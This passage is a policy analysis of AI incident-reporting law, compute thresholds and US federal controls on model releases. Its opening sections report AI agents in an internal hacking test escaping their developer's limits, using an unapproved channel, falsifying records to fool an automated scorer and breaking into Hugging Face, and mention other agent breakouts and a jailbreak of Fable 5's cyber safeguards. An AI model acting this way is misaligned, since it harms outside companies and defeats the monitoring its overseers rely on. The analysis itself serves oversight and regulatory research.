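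The deception clause provides the best argument that OpenAI had to report, because it requires no injury. The agents got past the limits OpenAI had set, communicated through a channel it had not approved, and falsified records to fool the automated scorer. Whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving the developer is debatable, but the scorer was part of a test OpenAI was running.

The deception clause exempts behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking and had not asked the models to deceive their developer or attack an outside company, so the exemption probably did not apply. That leaves whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not explain how to measure. An official could conclude that it did not, because Hugging Face contained the attack and the damage was limited, or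 that it did, because hundreds of agents working together outside their developer's control is what the clause is meant to cover.

Three of the clauses therefore did not apply because they required actual harm, and the fourth was open to argument because its standard of risk was vague. The state's conclusion is defensible, but a cautious developer would have filed a report. Much of the evidence of deception became public only on 26 August, three weeks after a 15-day deadline starting on 20 July would have passed.

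### Whether the breach was reportable in the EU

The answer in the EU depends first on which models the AI Act covers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Zhang Ying argues that this creates a serious gap, because the models that escape control may be ones a company is still testing and never intends to sell. Andrš (2026) argues instead, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it.

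OpenAI's case for using this exclusion is weaker than the debate might suggest, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside the research prototype that led it. On 28 July OpenAI stated that no model "planned for upcoming release" was involved in exploiting Hugging Face, which implies that Sol had already been released. A breach by the prototype alone would be harder to bring under the Act.

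The next condition is harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of several outcomes:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** There were no reports of either.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but a library of models is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the company contained the attack.
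- **Infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.** This might apply if the agents had exposed personal data. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** A break-in to a company's servers could qualify if the law counts data and repair costs as property damage. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

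Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the breach. They add that the Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future breaches may not be.

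They have the stronger argument when the company has signed the Code. A company that has promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days can hardly claim that a break-in by hundreds of its own agents was too minor to report. A developer that had not signed could make a much stronger case for not reporting. The Act's wording may make a statutory duty depend on whether a company has signed a voluntary code, which would be strange.

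OpenAI notified the AI Office. It published a statement on 21 July, a day after it found the evidence and well within the Code's five-day deadline. The Commission could not yet enforce the reporting duty. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports that, according to a spokesperson, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security and safety practices. It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Incident reports should arguably have given officials much of this information already.

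The uncertainty had practical effects in a later incident, known as "RubyGems". OpenAI did not file a formal report on it, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

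### More breakouts, and how companies disclosed them

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Anthropic later published a detailed report on its incidents. The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, some of which probably would not have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet. But voluntary disclosure soon became less reliable.

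Fischer and Presta describe two later cases. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

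OpenAI apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Reporting laws are meant to prevent this kind of delay by separating the first notice from the full explanation. California lets a developer amend its report for that reason. But the California rule would probably not have helped in the Australian case, because the breach would have been reportable only if it had caused an injury or met the vague test for deception.

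Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal statute clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and that the main computer-crime law requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. Their bill would require reports of loss of control, among other events, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The breach began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report of it. The draft dates from 13 July, before the breach became public.

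### The proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI proposed defining such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

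This definition would fix the main problem, because it doesn't require an injury. The duty to monitor would also address the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. But the definition covers only danger to third parties' secrets, so an agent that escaped its test environment and moved through its own developer's network might not count. Near misses of this kind are the most useful to report, because they give warning before anyone outside the company is harmed.

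GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, goes much further, and some of its proposals resemble existing practice in aviation. It recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, as a flight recorder does, and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner. Safe-harbour arrangements would encourage early and candid reports, and regulators would check that developers fixed the failures and shared the lessons.

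The broadest version would require developers to report every incident in which an agent gets around a restriction. Agents do this in small ways quite often, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A state office with few technical staff might overlook a serious report among the minor ones. Aviation handles large numbers of minor reports by having trained analysts read them and reserving full investigations for serious events. California would need such analysts and a workable way to distinguish minor incidents from serious ones, which the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" does not provide.

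### What California and New York did next

Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. In mid-September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the order, he also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and asked them how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

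It also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models and systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The laws address the lack of established AI auditors that Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020.

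The state's report of 18 November recommends requiring developers to use such checkers for independent testing during training, development and deployment, and setting baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and requiring each company to have a verified plan for containing and shutting down its models. Under the proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

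Most of these recommendations need new legislation, and the summary from the governor's office does not define the incidents that developers would have to report. That definition will matter as much as the new powers, because officials can order an emergency shutdown only if they know about the emergency. In July, the state learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to disclose it publicly.

New York is further along with enforcement but has kept the narrow definition. On 10 November it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A new state office will administer the law, and a research centre at Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and public funds, will help it review companies'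 safety frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again in the same way in 2027, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would apply only if OpenAI decided that the breach fell under the deception clause.

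## Capable models trained below the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figure as its threshold, so it leaves out some models that were at the frontier.

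### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which did much to establish compute as a proxy for ability. He now says that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

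When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might escape it (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*). Since June 2026 the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting rules that would cover more of its own models, though the extra burden would be modest because it already has to deal with the EU's threshold of 10^25.

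In a note from early 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Some later models presumably were, and McCandlish's "most" suggests that a few of the 2026 models exceeded 10^26. If so, Anthropic itself still comes under SB 53, but the duties to publish a transparency report at release and to report critical safety incidents apply only to the models above the threshold.

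McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, a later post said that the totals include reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether they also include the compute used to generate training data, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that some of the models were probably below 10^26. Nesov's outside estimate, based on chip numbers, prices and model sizes, was therefore probably too high by a factor of three or more for those models. A regulator without Anthropic's records might do no better.

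McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim is hard to confirm without OpenAI's compute figures, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. The breach also did not meet most of SB 53's other conditions.

### Why the same ability needs less training compute

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a method that gets the same result with fewer parameters or tokens needs less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the models are the same size, this training takes less than a sixth of the compute. Mixtures of experts also save compute.

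Reinforcement learning adds ability after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and McCandlish's coauthor on the scaling-law paper, published figures on this the same day. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The later o3 also had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

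SB 53 and the EU Act both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a capable model can still fall below their thresholds if each of those operations adds more ability than an operation in pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. It also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model with 10^25 operations of pretraining and 10^23 of fine-tuning would count as 1.01 × 10^25, but it might perform like a model trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning has become more important since then, so its share of the total is probably higher now.

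*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of another model. It can transfer powerful abilities for a fraction of the compute, because the second model benefits from the training already done on the first. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25. Only the large model is above the threshold in California's SB 53. If a different company trains the smaller one, that company may have no frontier model under the law. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, was meant to close this gap by covering models distilled from a covered model, and Arizona legislators copied the idea in a bill. New York has since amended its law to bring it closer to California's.

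Developers and users can also use more computation during *inference*, when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers from which a program selects the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that does much more work per answer, though these figures are illustrative. The saving in training is partly deferred to inference, where the extra computation recurs with every question.

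### A fixed threshold after one, two and three years

Suppose that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. Nesov guessed that methods that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. This estimate is current but weak. Developers have much better data than outsiders, but they rarely publish it.

If training a model to have some ability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take 10^26 / 3^t operations after t years. The costs below use Jack Clark's 2024 figure of $69 million for 10^26 operations, and assume that training goes without mishap and that computing doesn't get cheaper.

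| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Cost | What a run just below 10^26 could match, in today's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $69 million | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $23 million | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.7 million | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |

After one year, a developer could reproduce the ability with a third of the compute, well below the US state threshold. After two years, the model would only just exceed the EU's threshold, and after three it would be below both. By then, a developer that used just under 10^26 operations could build a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today.

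A fixed threshold would still cover the largest training runs, as long as companies kept using what they saved to train bigger models. It would first stop covering models behind the frontier. McCandlish's disclosure is surprising because some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as assumed here, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset about 2.1 years of progress. It would offset 3.3 years if the compute needed only halved each year, and 1.4 years if it fell to a fifth. The 10^26 threshold has been in use since October 2023. If the compute needed has fallen to a third each year since then, an ability that took 10^26 operations that month now takes about 3 × 10^24.

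A constant rate is a simplification, because many new methods save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, companies with the largest runs get most of the benefit, and a dangerous ability might reach small developers more slowly than the table implies.

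### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

In 2024, Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds for more than their lack of scientific support. In Ansari's summary, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. She also objected that the thresholds ignore improvements in how people run a model after training. A fixed number might therefore quickly become obsolete.

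Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI responded in *Training Compute Thresholds* that Hooker had raised relevant problems but paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. In their scheme, compute only selects models for a closer look, and tests and risk assessments then determine which safeguards a model needs. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks, it similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and does a fuller assessment only if it does.

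They also argued that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable, but using less compute with the same algorithms produces a weaker model. They described better algorithms as natural progress, not a way of evading the rules. That fairly describes the developer's motives, but the regulator still has the same problem of a capable model below the threshold.

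Using the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a developer can show in the second stage that its model is safe. The EU allows for this by making its presumption rebuttable. The filter is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model it misses never reaches the second stage. This is a reason to set the first threshold low, since wrongly including a model can be corrected later, while missing one mostly can't.

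Heim and Koessler recognised that a high threshold could miss risky models. They suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements after pretraining, and wanted regulators to consider updating a threshold at least every couple of months. California copied the White House's number without adding a margin or requiring such frequent reviews, and only the legislature can change it. The Claude models are therefore better evidence against California's use of a compute threshold than against the first-filter argument.

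They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. McCandlish's statement makes both expectations look less secure, but it does not show that either was wrong, since some of the models might have used 9 × 10^25 operations.

Heim and Koessler's other principle was that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, is roughly consistent with this. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the rule requires investors to notify the government of certain transactions involving models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and bans certain transactions involving models above 10^25. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure,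 a fairly light duty, yet its threshold of 10^26 is ten times the Treasury's threshold for a ban.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation, and so release worse models. This seems unlikely when crossing the threshold mainly means having to publish more documents. The concern would be more serious for a law with expensive duties, especially one that applied to small companies.

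### Pretraining, inference and what the laws assume

The laws also rest on the assumption that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments were writing this assumption into rules just as evidence grew that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Large AI companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer when it answers. If pretraining stopped producing better models, rules that applied only to very large pretraining runs would no longer reliably cover the most capable models.

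Nearly two years later, the condition in Caputo's argument has been only partly met. Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published curves in which pretraining loss still falls from one generation of models to the next. But GPT-4o and o3 show that a company can make a large advance without improving pretraining, and that alone is a problem for a rule based on the size of the training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have both become more important.

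In September 2026 Ansari compared the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and a British code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. SB 53, which was not in the comparison, also defines a frontier model by training compute alone. Companies do have duties over how covered models behave in use, such as reporting incidents, but running a model below the training threshold with a thousand times the usual computation does not make it a covered model.

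Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 of them rely on technology already in commercial use. This finding applies to a cooperative company and users of low to medium ability, but none of the 20 methods would be adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. Cloud companies could check their customers, though this is easier for training than for inference. A customer who rents a training cluster is large and easy to identify, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Inspecting those requests also intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who runs a small model on their own computer avoids the cloud companies altogether.

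An inference threshold would therefore be a poor first filter. It is more practical to change the tests so that evaluators give a model as much computation per task as a determined attacker could afford. But a law can require such a test only for the models it covers.

### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

On the three criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider, which favour training compute, the alternatives compare as follows:

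| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly, from chips and time | Goes out of date too |
| Compute threshold that falls by formula | Yes | Yes | Partly, from chips and time | Somebody has to guess the rate |
| Compute threshold tied to the largest run | Only if rivals disclose their totals | Fairly | Partly, from chips and time | Rises even if the danger does not |
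| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Unrelated to what the model can do |
| Company research compute or spending | Roughly | No agreed categories | With an auditor | Nobody has tried it as a legal trigger |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Fairly | With access to the model | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Measured capability | No | No | With access and expertise | Available late, and easy to dispute |

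A formula could divide the threshold by three every year, to match the assumed rate of progress. After five years it would be at 4 × 10^23, not much more than the compute used to train GPT-3. On Clark's figures, a run of that size costs less than $300,000, which many universities could afford. Heim and Koessler saw a dilemma, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold so that it still covers dangerous models, but also a reason to raise it to spare small developers. They also described a threshold set at, or ten times below, the largest training run to date. It would rise as training runs grew and gradually stop covering models that are still as dangerous as before. The European Commission can revise its threshold in either direction but has not done so.

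**Company size.** Revenue does well on all three criteria and deals with the dilemma better than a formula does. SB 53 already reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That test exempts universities and start-ups, so California no longer needs a high compute threshold to protect them. The legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers, as Anthropic proposes, without adding work for anyone else. The law would still miss a small company with a very capable model, as it does now.

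Research compute is a more relevant basis than revenue for deciding which companies have extra duties. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to regularly disclose how they allocate their compute, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. They designed the disclosures as a first step towards slowing AI development, but a legislature could also use the research figure to set a threshold for extra duties. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing three measures with the public, including compute allocation.

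A company-wide total has an advantage over a total for each model because it includes failed experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of larger models used for distillation, and nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. A more efficient algorithm would not necessarily reduce the total, because companies tend to use the compute they save for more research. The difficulty is that a company could classify a project as safety research or customer service when it also makes the next model more capable, and the auditor would need to know the work well enough to object.

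Capability tests of the finished model come too late to trigger duties that apply during training, and developers can manipulate the results. The general definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers models no more than a year behind the best. The paper warns that if test scores improved more slowly for a while, the number of covered systems could change sharply even though the systems themselves had not changed.

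Pretraining loss looks like a compromise, because a developer can forecast it before training and it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it, among other measures, to set common limits on their models. Kaplan objected that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. A company could also change its training, at almost no cost, in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would measure loss together with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

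Another candidate is *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. A model trained with 10^25 operations would count as 3 × 10^25 if its developer's methods were three times as efficient as those of a reference year. This would correct the problem in the numerical example. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure effective compute, and an outsider would need to know the developer's most closely guarded methods. Heim and Koessler recommended that companies use it internally but advised regulators against it.

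Most proposals now combine several measures, and their coverage depends heavily on whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue tests. Apart from its clause on distillation, New York's original definition required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. Each condition added with "and" exempts more models. To cover capable models trained with little compute, a law needs another way to bring them in, such as the EU's provision letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 operations.

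One workable version of the law would apply to developers that had large revenues or used a lot of compute for research. It would cover all their models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any smaller ones that did well on a test of dangerous capabilities. This would probably include some harmless models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that regulators with enough technical knowledge could exempt them quickly, which would make such mistakes less serious.

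California's expert report of November 2026 also leaned towards company-wide rules, recommending baseline standards for all AI companies. The Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions four weeks after McCandlish's statement, and could use them to ask the legislature for a lower threshold.

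## US federal control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all its customers. The department did not rely on a compute threshold, a published test or a reported incident. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### How the June order decides which models count

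Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It does not define the term by compute, cost or revenue. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

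Unlike compute, this test measures a dangerous ability directly, but it measures only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although the law firm King & Spalding describes them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before it is released to the public.

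An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. Critics worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Section 3(c) addresses this worry by providing that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up little by including this clause, because the president would have needed a statute to create such a requirement and, as Just Security points out, the order does not invoke one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

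### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

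The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to press reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, the warning came from another US company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

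Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published nothing that would let anyone test it.

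On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a third letter, dated 30 June, as stating that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The models returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds.

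### The legal authority

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells a company it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. They had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

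Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

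Both grounds are open to challenge. The January 2025 export rule had covered a model's weights, but the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology, which the department had never done. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. Customers who use a model over the internet do not receive a copy, and the department had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The second ground fits the facts better, since a model that writes working attack code would plainly interest a foreign intelligence service. But that ground applies only to particular countries, and the letter also covered people from elsewhere, such as Canadians.

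Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Because the department withdrew its demand after 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers at launch. It showed the government what the models could do and, at officials' request, released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly.

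OpenAI cited no order that compelled it to wait. But Anthropic had lost its two best products two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason not to risk refusing.

The main part of the attack on Hugging Face also began on 8 July. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, which officials had just finished considering for release. Their review concerned who outside OpenAI could use the models. Government controls that apply only to releases do not cover accidents like this breach, which came from a test inside the company.

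### The framework that the government will not publish

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who described it to reporters. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*), the framework asks for pre-release testing only of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It exempts US companies' open models, which anyone can download. Officials may have wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but the exemption is hard to defend on security grounds because nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening.

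People familiar with the framework also told Ramkumar that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art. They expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Musk's SpaceX.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office cited exemptions for classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged government documents. The Information's *Trump Administration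 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement in the lawsuit.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might also help attackers. It is harder to see why the whole framework must be secret. Officials discussed it with executives from the leading AI companies on 4 August, so the companies it affects know at least some details that the public doesn't.

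### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that federal controls on model releases amount to licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Conner made the fuller argument in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's view, no single step created the system, but the steps together let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

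Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to a power without published rules. Officials could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, and nobody outside would know. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so some people suspected that the June letter was a reprisal, though no public evidence settles whether it was.

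Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the system "licensing in disguise" and considered it worse than open licensing because companies cannot trace or dispute a decision. It also argued that companies can expect retaliation if they avoid the voluntary tests. The Anthropic case doesn't fit that claim well, since the company says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government. If so, cooperating did not protect it, which is arguably more worrying for other developers.

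The government denies that it licenses models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The article also reports that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice developers used to make. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because "that level of government overreach" would chill speech and innovation.

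The denial is accurate about the order, which compels nobody, but not about the letter of 12 June. For 18 days Anthropic needed the government's permission to provide two models to foreigners, and in practice to anyone. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear because OpenAI agreed to a request, though it could hardly have treated the request as optional.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July. According to Roll Call (2026), it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The bill has not become law.

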